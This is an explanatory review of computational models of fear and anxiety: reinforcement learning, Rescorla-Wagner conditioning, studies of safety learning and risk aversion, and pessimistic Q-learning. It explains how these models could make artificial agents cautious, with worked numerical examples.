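# Computational models of fear and anxiety and their use for cautious artificial agents

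## Fear, anxiety and learning from reward and punishment

Fear and anxiety are states that prepare people and animals to deal with danger. They are useful in moderation, but in excess they can turn into phobias, generalised anxiety disorder and related conditions. Yamamori and Robinson (2023), in *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, count these conditions among the leading causes of disability.

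Computational psychiatry studies such conditions with mathematical models of how people learn and decide. A model is a set of equations that could have generated the behaviour seen in an experiment. It has a few adjustable parameters, such as how quickly a person revises an expectation after a surprise. Researchers fit these parameters to each participant and then compare anxious people with others. *Modeling Trait Anxiety* (Raymond, Steele and Seriès, 2017) explains that a difference in a fitted parameter points to a process that could have made the groups differ, which a difference in reaction times alone does not.

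Many of the equations come from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a learner discovers by trial and error which actions bring the most reward and the least punishment over time. Engineers use the same mathematics to train artificial agents, and some have altered it to make those agents cautious. Schulz and Dayan (2020), in *Computational Psychiatry for Computers*, also proposed studying the failures of machines with concepts developed for people in computational psychiatry. They argued that people and machines both have to choose well over the long run in a changing world that they only partly know, and that nothing with finite computing power can do this perfectly.

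### Near threats and distant ones

Fear is the response to a present or imminent threat, and anxiety is the response to one that is distant, uncertain or only possible. A walker feels fear when facing a growling dog, and anxiety when hesitating at a gate that might have a dog behind it. Rats also respond differently to the two kinds of threat. In a classic experiment that Raymond and colleagues recount, the smell of a cat made rats stop what they were doing and assess the risk, whereas an actual cat made them flee to their burrows or freeze. Anti-anxiety drugs changed the response to the smell much more than the response to the cat, which is some evidence that the distinction is real. However, Yamamori and Robinson warn that it may be too simple a description of the brain.

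The psychologists Fanselow and Lester put the distinction on a sliding scale in 1988. Their predatory imminence continuum runs from complete safety to being eaten, and it has three broad stages:

- **Pre-encounter.** An animal has left its shelter to forage where predators may live, but has detected none. *Electrocortical and Physiological Correlates of Memory and Attention* (2026), a study of how people anticipate threats, lists risk assessment and heightened vigilance as typical here.
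- **Post-encounter.** The animal has detected the threat. It freezes, its heart slows, its attention fixes on the predator, and its body prepares for fight or flight.
- **Circa-strike.** The attack is starting or about to start, and the animal fights or flees.

The defensive stage depends on time, probability and psychological distance as well as physical distance (*Investigation of human defence responses in a virtual reality environment*, 2026). For example, a tiger one metre away behind glass is a less imminent threat than a loose one at fifty metres.

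Close and distant threats seem to call for different kinds of control. Mobbs, Headley and colleagues (2020) argue in *Space, Time, and Fear* that close threats trigger a small set of reflexive, short-sighted actions, since there is no time to compare many options. Distant threats leave time to imagine outcomes, replay past events and plan. The two kinds of control often work together, and a safe animal can use planning to train the quick reactions it will need later. Freezing at a detected predator falls between the two cases, because the threat is present, which makes the response fear, but the animal may still have time to prepare.

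Computational models of fear deal with defensive reactions to threat, not with what fear feels like. Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues (2015), in *The ecology of human fear*, describe the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's complaint that the word "fear" lumps conscious feelings together with behaviour and bodily changes. He proposed studying defensive reactions separately from feelings. Schulz and Dayan consider only bad decisions and explicitly leave out emotions, because researchers still dispute what emotions are, even in animals. In a model, then, fear is a learned prediction of harm that drives defensive action. In people, such predictions are also linked to bodily changes. Yamamori and Robinson report that skin conductance follows the threat values that a fitted model calculates on each trial. A robot can use the same kind of prediction to back away from a stairwell, but this similarity to human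 computation is not evidence that the robot feels anything.

### Values and prediction errors

An RL problem has a learner, usually called an agent, and an environment. At each step the agent observes a *state* (where it is and what is around it), takes an *action*, and receives a reward or a punishment along with a new state. Its *policy* is its rule for picking actions in each state. The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of future rewards and punishments with later ones discounted:

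Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, negative for a punishment, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a harm of −20 counts in full if it comes on the next step, but as about −7.7 if it comes on the tenth. With a low γ, distant dangers, the kind that provoke anxiety, add almost nothing to the sum.

The agent cannot see its future return, so it learns an estimate. The *value* of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there, and the value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the return that it can expect after taking that action. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 thesis, improves these estimates one experience at a time. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, use it as their standard example. After each action the agent computes a *prediction error*, δ, and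 moves its old estimate a fraction η of the way towards the new evidence:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η δ

The term with "max" is the value of the best action available in the next state, s′.

Suppose an agent values entering a passage at 2. It enters, scrapes itself (r = −1), and comes out in a place where its best action is worth 5. With γ = 0.9, the evidence is −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, so the prediction error is +1.5. With η = 0.2, the value of entering rises to 2.3. It rises despite the scrape because the value of the place beyond more than offsets the pain. On the next trip a trap springs and r = −10. The evidence is now −5.5, the error is −7.8, and the value drops to 0.74.

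Modellers often turn values into choices with a softmax rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/τ) and the temperature τ sets how random the choices are. If turning back is worth 0, the agent enters again about 68 per cent of the time at τ = 1 and about 98 per cent at τ = 0.2, so a single severe injury has barely deterred it. Mahajan and Seymour start from this difficulty. An ordinary RL agent learns from its mistakes, but it cannot learn from a mistake that destroys it.

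The update is also optimistic because it takes the maximum over later actions, so it values the far side of the passage as if the agent were sure to act well there. Some models of anxiety instead use pessimistic valuation, which gives some weight to the worst later actions.

Neuroscientists have long linked the reward prediction errors in mathematical models of learning to brief bursts of dopamine from the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain. They have since found related signals for both rewards and punishments elsewhere in the brain.

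### Habit, planning and reflex

Q-learning is *model-free*: the agent stores how well each action has turned out, but not why. Choosing an action then takes little computation, but when the world changes, the agent can update its stored values only through new experience. A *model-based* agent learns which states follow from which actions and what reward each action brings, and it uses this model to plan ahead. If it learns that the trap is gone, it can revalue the passage without entering it. Planning takes more computation, especially in complex environments. Psychologists make a similar distinction between habitual and goal-directed behaviour. Hybrids such as Dyna use a learned model to generate simulated experience for training model-free values.

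Yamamori and Robinson describe the two-step task, the usual test for distinguishing model-free from model-based learning. A first choice leads to one of two second-stage states with 70 per cent probability and to the other with 30 per cent. A second choice there may bring a win or a punishment. If a model-free learner wins after a rare transition, it tends to repeat the first choice, since a win followed it. A model-based learner tends to switch, because the other first choice leads to the winning state more often. People show a mixture of the two patterns, including when they are avoiding punishment.

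Evidence that anxious people plan less is mixed. Some studies found a shift towards model-free choice when participants viewed unpleasant images or were under social stress. Inducing anxiety with carbon-dioxide-rich gas had no such effect, and compulsiveness is a better predictor of weaker planning than anxiety is. In a different task, 1,025 people had to infer how a predator would behave. *Transdiagnostic mental health symptom dimensions predict use of flexible model-based inference* (2026) reports that people with more inattentive symptoms predicted the predator's behaviour better and that people with more externalising symptoms made more wrong inferences. In the modelling, differences in how much people relied on goal-directed reasoning explained both results.

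Model-free and model-based learning are both forms of *instrumental control*, which means choosing actions by their learned consequences. In a *Pavlovian response*, the predicted value of a situation instead triggers a built-in tendency, such as approaching food or withdrawing from danger, whether or not it helps. This is quick and needs little learning, because the agent only has to know that a situation is bad, not which action would improve it. But the reflex can make things worse. Schulz and Dayan cite a 1986 experiment by W. A. Hershberger in which a cup of food retreated at twice the speed of any chick that approached it and came closer when the chick backed away. The chicks' built-in tendency to approach food therefore drove it further away.

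Yamamori and Robinson describe an experiment that shows the same conflict in people and links it to the distance of the threat. Participants learned, for each cue, whether to press a button or hold still. In some trials an unpleasant sound was already playing and the correct response could stop it, while in others the trial began in silence and the correct response could prevent the sound. People were more accurate at learning to press than to hold still when the sound was already playing, but better at holding still when it was only a future possibility. A present threat therefore biases people towards action and a possible one towards inhibition, which helps when that is the correct response and hurts otherwise. This bias is stronger in people with anxiety disorders.

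*Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) treats the conflict as a trade-off between safety and efficiency, because reflexive withdrawal protects a learner that does not yet know the consequences of its actions but also keeps it away from rewards. In models with a separate Pavlovian fear system, the fear weight ω is that system's share of influence over the choice.

### Two ways to make a learner safe

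Engineers have proposed many modifications of RL for settings where errors have serious consequences. In a 2015 survey, García and Fernández sorted them into two families. One changes what the agent optimises, and the other changes only how the agent explores while learning. Mahajan and Seymour adopted this division in their October 2026 review and matched each family with findings from neuroscience.

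The simplest member of the first family subtracts a penalty for risk from the expected return. If variance is the measure of risk, the agent maximises

E[G] − λ Var(G)

where λ sets how much it dislikes risk. Take one route that always pays 5 and another that pays 0 or 12 with equal chance. The second has the higher average, 6, but its variance is 36, so with λ = 0.1 it scores only 2.4 and the agent picks the first. Nothing harmful could have happened on the second route. Variance penalises good luck as heavily as bad, and Mahajan and Seymour see this as its main defect as a measure of safety. Other members of the family aim more directly at harm. Pessimistic valuation belongs here, as does conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst fraction of cases. Constrained RL keeps harm in a separate account with a ceiling on it. Robust methods cover a different worry, that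 the agent's picture of the world is wrong. The designer specifies a set of plausible environments, and the agent chooses the policy that does best in the least favourable of them.

Methods in the second family keep the ordinary return as the agent's objective but guide the agent while it gathers experience. Gehring and Precup proposed in 2013 to track how large an action's prediction errors usually are and to favour actions with small ones. The agent ranks actions by Q(s, a) + κ C(s, a), where C is minus the average absolute error and κ sets the weight on predictability. If two actions both have Q = 3 but typical errors of 0.5 and 4, they score 2.75 and 1 when κ = 0.5, so the agent tries the more predictable one first.

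A learner can also start with some knowledge. Engineers can train an agent on a teacher's demonstrations before it acts on its own. Animals have innate priors, and Mahajan and Seymour interpret neophobia, the fear of new things, as a pessimistic initial value. Such a value is meant to fade with experience. If a harmless place starts at −5 and its true value is 0, a learner with a learning rate of η = 0.2 will have raised its estimate to about −1.6 after five visits and to about −0.5 after ten. But an agent that stays away keeps its estimate of −5 indefinitely. This loss of evidence through avoidance is called information restriction.

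According to Mahajan and Seymour, AI research has done more to formalise the first family, and more can be learned about the second from experiments on animals and people. Their mapping is useful, though it is an interpretation of existing work. They leave open whether anyone can design tasks that separate pessimism about one's own future control from sensitivity to the worst outcomes, since both can look like generic caution. Both families also have drawbacks. Mahajan and Seymour cite theoretical results in which stricter safety constraints slow the learning of rewards and greater sensitivity to risk increases the amount of experience an agent needs.

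### Three sources of bad decisions

Caution that gives up reward is not always a fault, and when it is, the fault can have different sources. *Decision-Theoretic Psychiatry* (Huys, Guitart-Masip and colleagues, 2015) divides failures of decision making into those that arise from how the task is framed, from the mechanisms that solve it, and from the experience that the environment has supplied. Schulz and Dayan call these the wrong problem, the wrong solution and the wrong environment, and find examples in both people and machines.

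An agent solves the wrong problem when it competently pursues an objective that it should not have. Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns the Earth into paperclips is an extreme example. Similarly, a person whose overriding aim is to rule out any catastrophe may reason soundly from that aim and still be more cautious than others find reasonable.

Wrong solutions are harder to avoid completely, because no agent can plan exactly over the long run and all of them rely on shortcuts. Someone who stops thinking a problem through too early will reach biased conclusions, and a model-free learner may keep taking an action after finding that it is no longer rewarded.

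An agent in the wrong environment has learned correctly, but from a world that has since changed or was never typical. Schulz and Dayan give the example of a child who grows up where promised rewards often fail to arrive and sensibly learns to take what is on offer now. If the child moves to a reliable home, the habit may survive, because a child who never waits never finds out that promised rewards now arrive. Some "cautious" controllers can get stuck in a related way. They act less as their uncertainty rises, which prevents overreactions but can also stop them learning at all. Trading programs have shut down in this way during sudden waves of buying and selling, and their withdrawal made the market swings worse.

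Mahajan and Seymour connect these faults with the two families of safe RL. Changing the objective risks solving the wrong problem, changing exploration risks reaching a wrong solution, and avoidance that persists after the danger has gone is a case of the wrong environment. These categories can overlap. Schulz and Dayan classify the chicks' pursuit of the retreating food as a case of the wrong environment, whereas Mahajan and Seymour treat Pavlovian biases as approximate solutions to the right problem. Both readings are defensible, depending on whether one attributes the failure to the reflex or to the unusual environment in which it operated.

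The classification matters most for choosing a remedy. Suppose the agent at the passage now refuses to enter, which looks the same from outside whatever the cause. If the agent knows the odds of the trap but weighs injury far more heavily than its designer intended, more experience will not help, and someone has to change the objective. If a withdrawal reflex is overriding sound values, the reflex needs less influence. If the trap was real but somebody has since removed it, the agent has to visit again to learn this, and its avoidance prevents it from doing so.

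Refusing to enter may also be right. Avoidance is overavoidance when it loses more than it protects, given the true dangers and a stated goal. This standard separates overavoidance from caution in all the models and machines that follow. With the earlier numbers, entering is worth 3.5 when the trap stays shut and −5.5 when it springs. An agent that wants the best average return should therefore stay out if the trap springs more than about 39 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent, entering is worth 2.6 on average, and the agent forfeits that each time it refuses. An agent instructed to avoid injury however much reward it gives up should stay out even at 10 per cent.

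## Learning what is dangerous and weighing it against reward

The simplest explanations of anxious avoidance are that a person has learned too quickly that something is dangerous, has learned too slowly that it is safe, or judges the danger correctly but minds it more than other people do. A model can represent each explanation with one parameter, respectively a learning rate for harm, a learning rate for the absence of harm, and a weight on punishment relative to reward.

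### How fear rises and fades

Much of the evidence about the learning rates comes from Pavlovian conditioning. A neutral cue, such as a coloured shape, repeatedly comes before something unpleasant until the cue alone provokes a defensive reaction. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the standard model of this process in 1972. It works like the Q-learning update but leaves out actions and later states. The learner keeps a threat value V for the cue, between 0 (harm never follows) and 1 (harm always follows). It corrects V after each outcome o, which is 1 if harm came and 0 if it did not:

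V ← V + η (o − V)

Modellers can split the learning rate η in two, so that people may learn at different speeds from harm and from its absence:

after harm: V ← V + ηₕ (1 − V)

after no harm: V ← V − ηₛ V

When the cue keeps appearing without the harm, V and the fear both fall. Psychologists call this extinction. Therapists try to bring it about through exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear under guidance.

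In the earlier example of the passage with the trap, suppose two agents watch from outside while other animals run through. Both start at V = 0 and learn about harm at a rate of ηₕ = 0.4, but one learns about safety at ηₛ = 0.3 and the other at 0.1. The trap springs five times in a row, which brings both to V = 0.92. Then somebody removes it. After ten harmless runs, the faster safety learner is at 0.03 and the slower one is still at 0.32. The faster learner needs 7 harmless runs to get below 0.1, and the slower one needs 22.

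Slow safety learning also distorts expectations while the danger is real. If the trap springs at random with probability p, V settles on average at

V* = p ηₕ / (p ηₕ + (1 − p) ηₛ)

With equal rates, this equals p. If the trap springs one time in five, the two agents' estimates settle around 0.25 and 0.5. The slow safety learner's estimate of 0.5 is above the 39 per cent at which staying out becomes the better choice, so it avoids a passage that is worth 1.7 to it on average. Watching for longer does not correct the estimate, because the bias comes from the update rule.

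V* depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so learning very fast from harm exaggerates danger just as much as learning slowly from safety. Extinction can separate the two explanations, because once the harm has stopped, only the rate of learning from safety, ηₛ, determines how fast the fear fades.

### Fear conditioning by smartphone

Kerr, Purves and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Modelling Reveals Slower Safety Learning and Threat Extinction*, used a smartphone app to measure these rates in 235 young adults. Two circles that differed in size and colour appeared one at a time, twelve times each. A half-second burst of unpleasantly loud noise followed one circle on nine of its twelve showings and never followed the other. At each showing, participants rated from 1 to 9 how sure they were that the noise would come. During a ten-minute break, they filled in the GAD-7, a seven-question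 scale of generalised anxiety scored from 0 to 21. Each circle then appeared 18 more times with no noise.

Nobody supervised the participants, and many did not do the task properly. Kerr and colleagues excluded those who took off their headphones, turned the volume below 80 per cent, restarted the app or did not find the noise very unpleasant, which left 145. They then compared 28 versions of the Rescorla–Wagner model. The best version had five learning rates. Three applied in the first phase, one for the threatening circle with noise, one for the same circle without noise, and one for the safe circle. The other two applied during extinction, one for each circle. This version also let expectations about the safe circle jump after the break, since many people who had learned that it was harmless became unsure again when the second phase began.

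People with higher anxiety scores were slower to learn that the safe circle was safe and that the threatening circle had become safe. The rank correlations were small, at −0.21 and −0.22, so anxiety and each learning rate shared less than 5 per cent of their variance. Anxious people did not learn faster from the noise (the correlation was −0.07), although Kerr and colleagues had predicted before the modelling that they would. Among the 88 participants who kept the volume at maximum and noticed which circle went with the noise, the two safety correlations strengthened to about −0.33.

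These findings have several limitations. In the sample of 145, slow extinction correlated with depression scores as much as with anxiety scores, and neither safety learning rate correlated with anxiety after the researchers controlled for depression. In the stricter sample, slow learning about the safe circle was associated with anxiety independently of depression. The study cannot establish whether slow safety learning makes people anxious or anxiety slows the learning, and participants answered the anxiety questions just after hearing a series of loud noises. Simple averages of the ratings correlated with anxiety nearly as well as the fitted rates did, so for a task this simple, the model mainly offers an explanation and does not clearly improve prediction.

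The pattern fits earlier laboratory work. *Anxiety as a disorder of uncertainty* (Brown, Price and Dombrovski, 2023) reviews studies in which people with anxiety disorders reacted more than other people to safe cues and kept reacting to the old threat cue during extinction, although they had not acquired a stronger fear of it. One of the computational studies in the review, by Abend and colleagues, compared 111 people who had anxiety disorders with 104 who did not. When the threatening cue appeared, the anxious group revised its expectations about the safe cue more slowly.

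### When learning slowly is right

Learning slowly about safety is sometimes better. If a trap springs at random one time in five, an agent will get through five runs in a row unharmed about a third of the time. After those five runs, an agent with ηₛ = 0.3 has cut its estimate of the danger by 83 per cent, and one with ηₛ = 0.1 by 41 per cent. The slower agent's estimate is more accurate if the trap is still there, but less accurate if the trap has been removed.

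The best learning rate therefore depends on why a prediction failed. The rate should be low in a noisy but stable world, where each outcome carries little information, and high in a world that changes often. Brown and colleagues argue that fear-related anxiety disorders come from difficulty telling these situations apart rather than from a general excess of learned threat. They rely largely on experiments like that of Browning and colleagues (2015), who tested 31 people in a stable block, where one option was better 75 per cent of the time, and a volatile block, where the better option switched every 20 trials. People with high trait anxiety, meaning a lasting tendency to be anxious, adjusted their learning rates less between the blocks, but only when the outcomes were unpleasant. A later study with the same design found the same effect with rewards.

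A learner can also adjust its own rate. In a hybrid of the Rescorla–Wagner model and a 1980 model by Pearce and Hall, the rate moves towards the size of the latest prediction error δ:

η ← c |δ| + (1 − c) η

Here c sets how strongly surprises change the learning rate. After a run of accurate predictions the learner barely reacts to a single outcome, and after a surprise it learns quickly. Yamamori and Robinson report that this model usually fits human fear conditioning better than a fixed rate does. Combat veterans with more severe post-traumatic stress symptoms had higher values of c, but people with more social anxiety had lower ones. These findings suggest that anxious people do not all share one learning rate.

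The simple model, in which a run of harmless outcomes overwrites the old threat value, also does not explain why people's fear often returns after successful extinction. The usual explanation is that people learn a second, competing association ("this cue is now safe") and keep the first. In one study that Yamamori and Robinson describe, fear was more likely to return in people who tended to form a new safety association than in people who modified the old one. Work with rats suggests that a gradual change from danger to safety, but not an abrupt one, encourages modification of the old association. But people who more often re-experienced their trauma were less inclined to form new associations, the opposite of what this account would suggest. An artificial agent that stores a single number per cue has no old association to recover, unless its designer gives it a memory for separate contexts.

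### How much a punishment counts

People in a conditioning experiment can only wait for the noise, but outside the laboratory they can usually avoid a threat, though they often have to give something up to do so. In the Geller–Seifter test, a classic animal test of this conflict, a rat can press a lever that delivers both food and electric shocks. Anti-anxiety drugs typically make rats press it more.

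Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser (2023), in *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, built a version of the approach-avoidance task for people. On each of 200 trials, participants chose between two pictures. Both could produce a coin, which counted towards a bonus payment, but one, the conflict option, could also produce a recording of a scream mixed with a high-pitched tone. The conflict option produced coins more often on average, but all the probabilities drifted over time, and participants had to learn them from experience. Both choices required a key press, so the researchers could not mistake reflexive freezing for reluctance to risk the scream.

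In the best-fitting model, a person estimates the chance of a coin and the chance of a scream for each option, with separate learning rates for rewards and punishments. The person then combines the estimates into a weight for each option:

W = βᵣ × P(coin) − βₚ × P(scream)

A softmax rule uses the weights on reward (βᵣ) and punishment (βₚ) to set the probability of each choice. Yamamori and colleagues summarised each participant by the ratio βᵣ/βₚ, which is lower when the participant gives punishment more weight relative to reward.

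The random drift pulled the chance of a coin towards 50 per cent for the conflict option and 35 per cent for the safe one, and the chance of a scream towards 50 per cent. At those values, preference switches from the safe option to the conflict option when βᵣ/βₚ rises above about 3.3, so a person with a ratio of 4 slightly prefers the conflict option and a person with a ratio of 2 prefers the safe one. Someone who always took the safe option at those odds would win about 30 fewer coins over the 200 trials than someone who always took the conflict option.

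The study had 372 participants after exclusions, and a planned replication had 627. Right after the task, participants rated how anxious it had made them. More anxious participants chose the conflict option less often and collected fewer rewards on average. The rank correlation between anxiety and choosing that option was about −0.07 in both samples. They avoided it most when a scream was likely. They also had lower ratios of reward to punishment sensitivity (rank correlations of −0.099 and −0.096, equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.15 in size). In a statistical mediation analysis, this ratio accounted for part of the link between anxiety and avoidance, but the learning rate for punishment did not reliably do so.

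These effects are very small. Participants also set their own volume, so the scream was more unpleasant for some than for others. When Yamamori and colleagues controlled for how unpleasant each person found it, anxiety was still associated with avoidance, but the ratio no longer mediated the association. Scores for clinical anxiety symptoms did not correlate with avoidance in either sample. The task may therefore be more informative about people who feel anxious while doing it than about people with anxiety disorders.

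It is also debatable whether the lost coins count as overavoidance. The screams were unpleasant, and someone who hates them may gladly give up coins to avoid them. If the goal is to collect as many coins as possible, though, the same choices lose more coins than they protect. We can't tell from a fitted sensitivity which goal a person ought to have.

### Combining the studies

Yamamori and colleagues found that people who felt more anxious learned from punishment, if anything, more slowly. But when 57 people repeated the task, their punishment learning rates in the two sessions correlated at −0.45, so the task does not measure that parameter reliably. The sensitivity ratio was reasonably consistent between sessions.

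In contrast, the meta-analysis *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022) found no difference in punishment learning rates between patients and controls in a conventional analysis. It combined 27 studies with 3,085 participants, of whom 1,242 had a mood or anxiety disorder, but only 14 of the studies had estimated punishment learning rates. The standardised difference was −0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.23. The conventional analysis also found that patients' choices were less consistent with their learned values, by about 0.2 standard deviations, which could reflect weaker sensitivity to outcomes, more exploration or poor concentration.

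To use all 27 studies, Pike and Robinson used each participant's fitted model to simulate how that person would have behaved on five standard tasks. They then fitted a common set of models to the simulated choices. With this method, patients had higher punishment learning rates (0.107 standard deviations) and very slightly lower reward learning rates (−0.021), and the difference in choice consistency disappeared.

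The method is ingenious, but it assumes that a model fitted to one task can predict the same person's behaviour on another, and Pike and Robinson themselves cite evidence that this often fails. The confidence interval around the punishment result, from 0.107 to 0.108, is misleadingly narrow because it reflects millions of simulated choices, and simulating more of them adds no information about the original patients. The method was poorer at recovering differences in sensitivity, so its failure to find any is weak evidence against the result of Yamamori and colleagues.

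Some later work supports faster learning from punishment. *Reward and punishment learning among people with a lifetime history of anxiety* (2025) reports it in the Iowa Gambling Task, where players learn from experience which decks of cards lose money. However, *Individuals with anxiety and depression use atypical decision strategies* (2024) warns that modellers can mistake a difference in strategy for a difference in learning rate.

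The meta-analysis does not directly contradict Kerr and colleagues, because it pooled anxiety with depression and included only tasks with money or points, where participants could act on what they learned. Kerr's participants heard a loud noise they could not control. The type of anxiety may matter too. In one study that Yamamori and Robinson review, people prone to worry learned more from threat than from safety, while people whose anxiety was mainly physical showed the reverse. Of the two claims, slower safety learning has more consistent support in fear conditioning. Faster learning from punishment remains plausible for tasks with choices, but the effect is small and depends on the method of analysis.

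### Risk or loss

Anxious people might turn down a gamble because they dislike losing or because they dislike not knowing what they will get. Decision researchers use "risk" when the odds are known and "uncertainty" when they are not, but clinical research seldom makes this distinction, according to *Decomposing Intolerance of Uncertainty* (2025). Tasks that state the odds require no learning, so they isolate how people weigh possible losses against rewards.

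Charpentier, Aylward and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety*, gave such a task to 25 people with generalised anxiety disorder and 23 controls. Some trials offered a sure gain or a 50–50 chance of a larger gain or nothing. Others offered nothing for certain or a 50–50 chance of a gain or a loss. The researchers fitted a model from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices:

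u(gamble) = ½ gain^ρ − ½ λ loss^ρ

u(sure) = sure^ρ

Here λ measures loss aversion, and λ = 2 means losses count double. When ρ is below 1, each extra pound adds less value than the one before, which makes a sure amount more attractive than a gamble with the same average.

Loss aversion was almost identical in the two groups, at 2.01 and 2.07. But ρ averaged 0.56 in the anxious group and 0.88 in the controls, a difference of 0.72 standard deviations. If the sure gain is £5, a person with the controls' average ρ takes the gamble when the prize is above about £11, while a person with the anxious group's average takes it only when the prize is above about £17. In such a gamble, the person can miss a gain but can't lose money. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that anxious people may overestimate the chance of the worse outcome even when they know the odds, which would produce the same refusals.

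That result has not held up well. Ferrari, Alexander and Seriès (2025), in *Risk and Loss Aversion and Attitude to COVID and Vaccines*, ran an adapted version online with 115 people, enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the original one. They found no difference in risk aversion but higher loss aversion in people with high GAD-7 scores (2.54 against 2.13), the opposite of the original result. An earlier study by Xu and colleagues had found the same pattern as theirs. The new result is also shaky, because it depended on fitting the high- and low-anxiety groups with separate assumptions. A version that treated everyone as one population fitted slightly better, but its correlation between anxiety and loss aversion (0.17) was just short of statistical significance.

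The experiments differed in ways that could have affected their results. Charpentier's participants had a diagnosis and made their choices while remembering pictures of faces and objects. Ferrari's were members of the public who saw the result of every gamble and could earn a bonus by winning, which may have encouraged everyone to take risks. Other evidence on loss aversion is also split. *Anxiety promotes memory for mood-congruent faces but does not alter loss aversion* (2016) found strong statistical evidence that trait anxiety had no effect, whereas *A novel approach to anxiety level prediction* (2024) found greater loss aversion in its more anxious group.

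There is better evidence for a general reluctance to take risks, though its size varies widely. A meta-analysis cited by Ferrari and colleagues found a small to moderate link between fear or anxiety and avoiding risk. Little of this link appears when researchers ask people about the risks they take. Hurd, Price and De Jesus (2024), in *Trait Anxiety and Domain-Specific Risk Taking*, combined ten samples and found an average correlation of −0.04 between trait anxiety and risk-taking, and −0.15 for social risks.

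Some of the disagreement probably comes from the questionnaires. Online samples contain few severely anxious people. In the two samples of Yamamori and colleagues, only 16 and 20 per cent of participants scored 10 or more on the GAD-7, a common threshold for clinically relevant symptoms. The GAD-7 measures general worry, while fear conditioning may be more relevant to phobias and post-traumatic stress. Its scores also correlated at 0.71 with depression scores in the study by Kerr and colleagues. Even closely correlated anxiety scales can give different results. Ferrari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between the GAD-7 and a standard measure of trait anxiety, but only the GAD-7 was associated with loss aversion.

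### The same numbers in an artificial agent

A designer could copy some of these parameters into an agent's reward function. The simplest is the weight on punishment:

r = benefit − k × harm

Here k has the same role as βₚ/βᵣ. Raising k from 1 to 2 makes the passage worth 2.5 if the trap stays shut and −15.5 if it springs. The probability of the trap springing above which the agent stays out falls from 39 to about 14 per cent. This added caution is useful if the designer had set the penalty for injury too low. If k = 1 was right, the agent now refuses many passages that it should enter.

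Loss aversion works in much the same way, except that its effect depends on where the designer sets the zero point. Because λ scales only losses, it has no effect on an agent that only ever receives gains, large or small.

Copying ρ is riskier. An agent with ρ = 0.56 would avoid variable rewards even when nothing harmful could happen, which is the same defect as the variance penalty. If the designer applies the curve to each reward separately, one reward of 12 counts as about 4, while twelve rewards of 1 still count as 12 in total. The agent would then learn to collect small rewards and pass up large ones, even when no risk is involved.

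Learning rates determine what the agent expects and do not change its goals, so they do not belong in the reward function. However, their effects combine with that of k. Suppose again that the trap has sprung five times, somebody has then removed it, and the agent keeps watching others run through. The table shows how many harmless runs the agent must see before it enters.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
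| ηₛ = 0.3 | 3 | 6 |
| ηₛ = 0.1 | 9 | 18 |

An agent that could learn only by entering would never observe those runs. For an agent that can learn by watching, doubling the weight on harm doubles the delay in this case, slow safety learning triples it, and both together make it six times as long.

A designer can distinguish slow safety learning from a heavy weight on harm by telling the agent the true odds. If a reliable source reports that a trap springs 20 per cent of the time, an agent that learns slowly about safety (ηₛ = 0.1, k = 1) will go in, because that figure is well below its threshold. An agent that weights harm more heavily (k = 2) will accept the figure but still stay out.

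## Pessimism about one's own later choices

An agent that expects to choose badly later may avoid too much, even if it knows the true odds and gives harm exactly the weight its designer intended. Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) proposed in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation* that this expectation explains several symptoms of anxiety: inflated estimates of danger, fear that spreads to harmless situations, and avoidance long before any threat appears.

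The proposal applies only to decisions followed by other decisions. In Yamamori and colleagues' coin-and-scream task, each trial ended after one choice, so expectations about later choices can't explain why anxious participants avoided the riskier picture.

### How ordinary planning contains fear

Cars can kill pedestrians, but someone who reliably waits for the signal at each crossing gains almost no extra protection from cars by staying at home. Zorowitz and colleagues use this example to make the general point that a danger poses little threat now if the person planning can avoid it later.

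Q-learning has this property because its update takes the maximum value over the actions available in the next state. If the best of those actions avoids a harm, the harm drops out of the calculation, so an avoidable harm makes only the last step into it unattractive. A reward makes a whole region attractive, because the best action is to collect it and its value therefore passes back to earlier and earlier states. If avoidance sometimes fails, the harm also passes back, in proportion to the chance of failure.

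### Mixing the best later action with the worst

Zorowitz and colleagues replaced the maximum with a mixture:

Q(s, a) = r + γ [w max Q(s′, a′) + (1 − w) min Q(s′, a′)]

The "min" term is the value of the worst action available in the next state, and w is the weight on the best action. When an action can lead to several next states, the agent averages the bracketed expression over them. Setting w = 1 gives ordinary planning, while at w = 0 the agent values every action as if it would take the worst available action from then on. The equation comes from engineering, where Gaskett introduced it in 2003 as β-pessimistic Q-learning, for agents in circumstances beyond their control. Mahajan and Seymour write it with Gaskett's β, the weight on the worst action, which equals 1 − w.

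Suppose a corridor ends in a harm of −10. At every point the agent can either take a safe exit worth 0 or go one step closer, and there is no discounting. One step from the harm, the best action is worth 0 and the worst −10. If the agent gives the best action a weight of w = 0.5 and the worst a weight of 1 − w, it values this position at −5. Two steps away, the worst action leads to the position valued at −5, so the value is −2.5. Three steps away it is −1.25. The value at distance d is −10 × (1 − w)ᵈ.

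| Steps from the harm | w = 1 | w = 0.9 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −5 | −8 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.1 | −2.5 | −6.4 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.01 | −1.25 | −5.12 |

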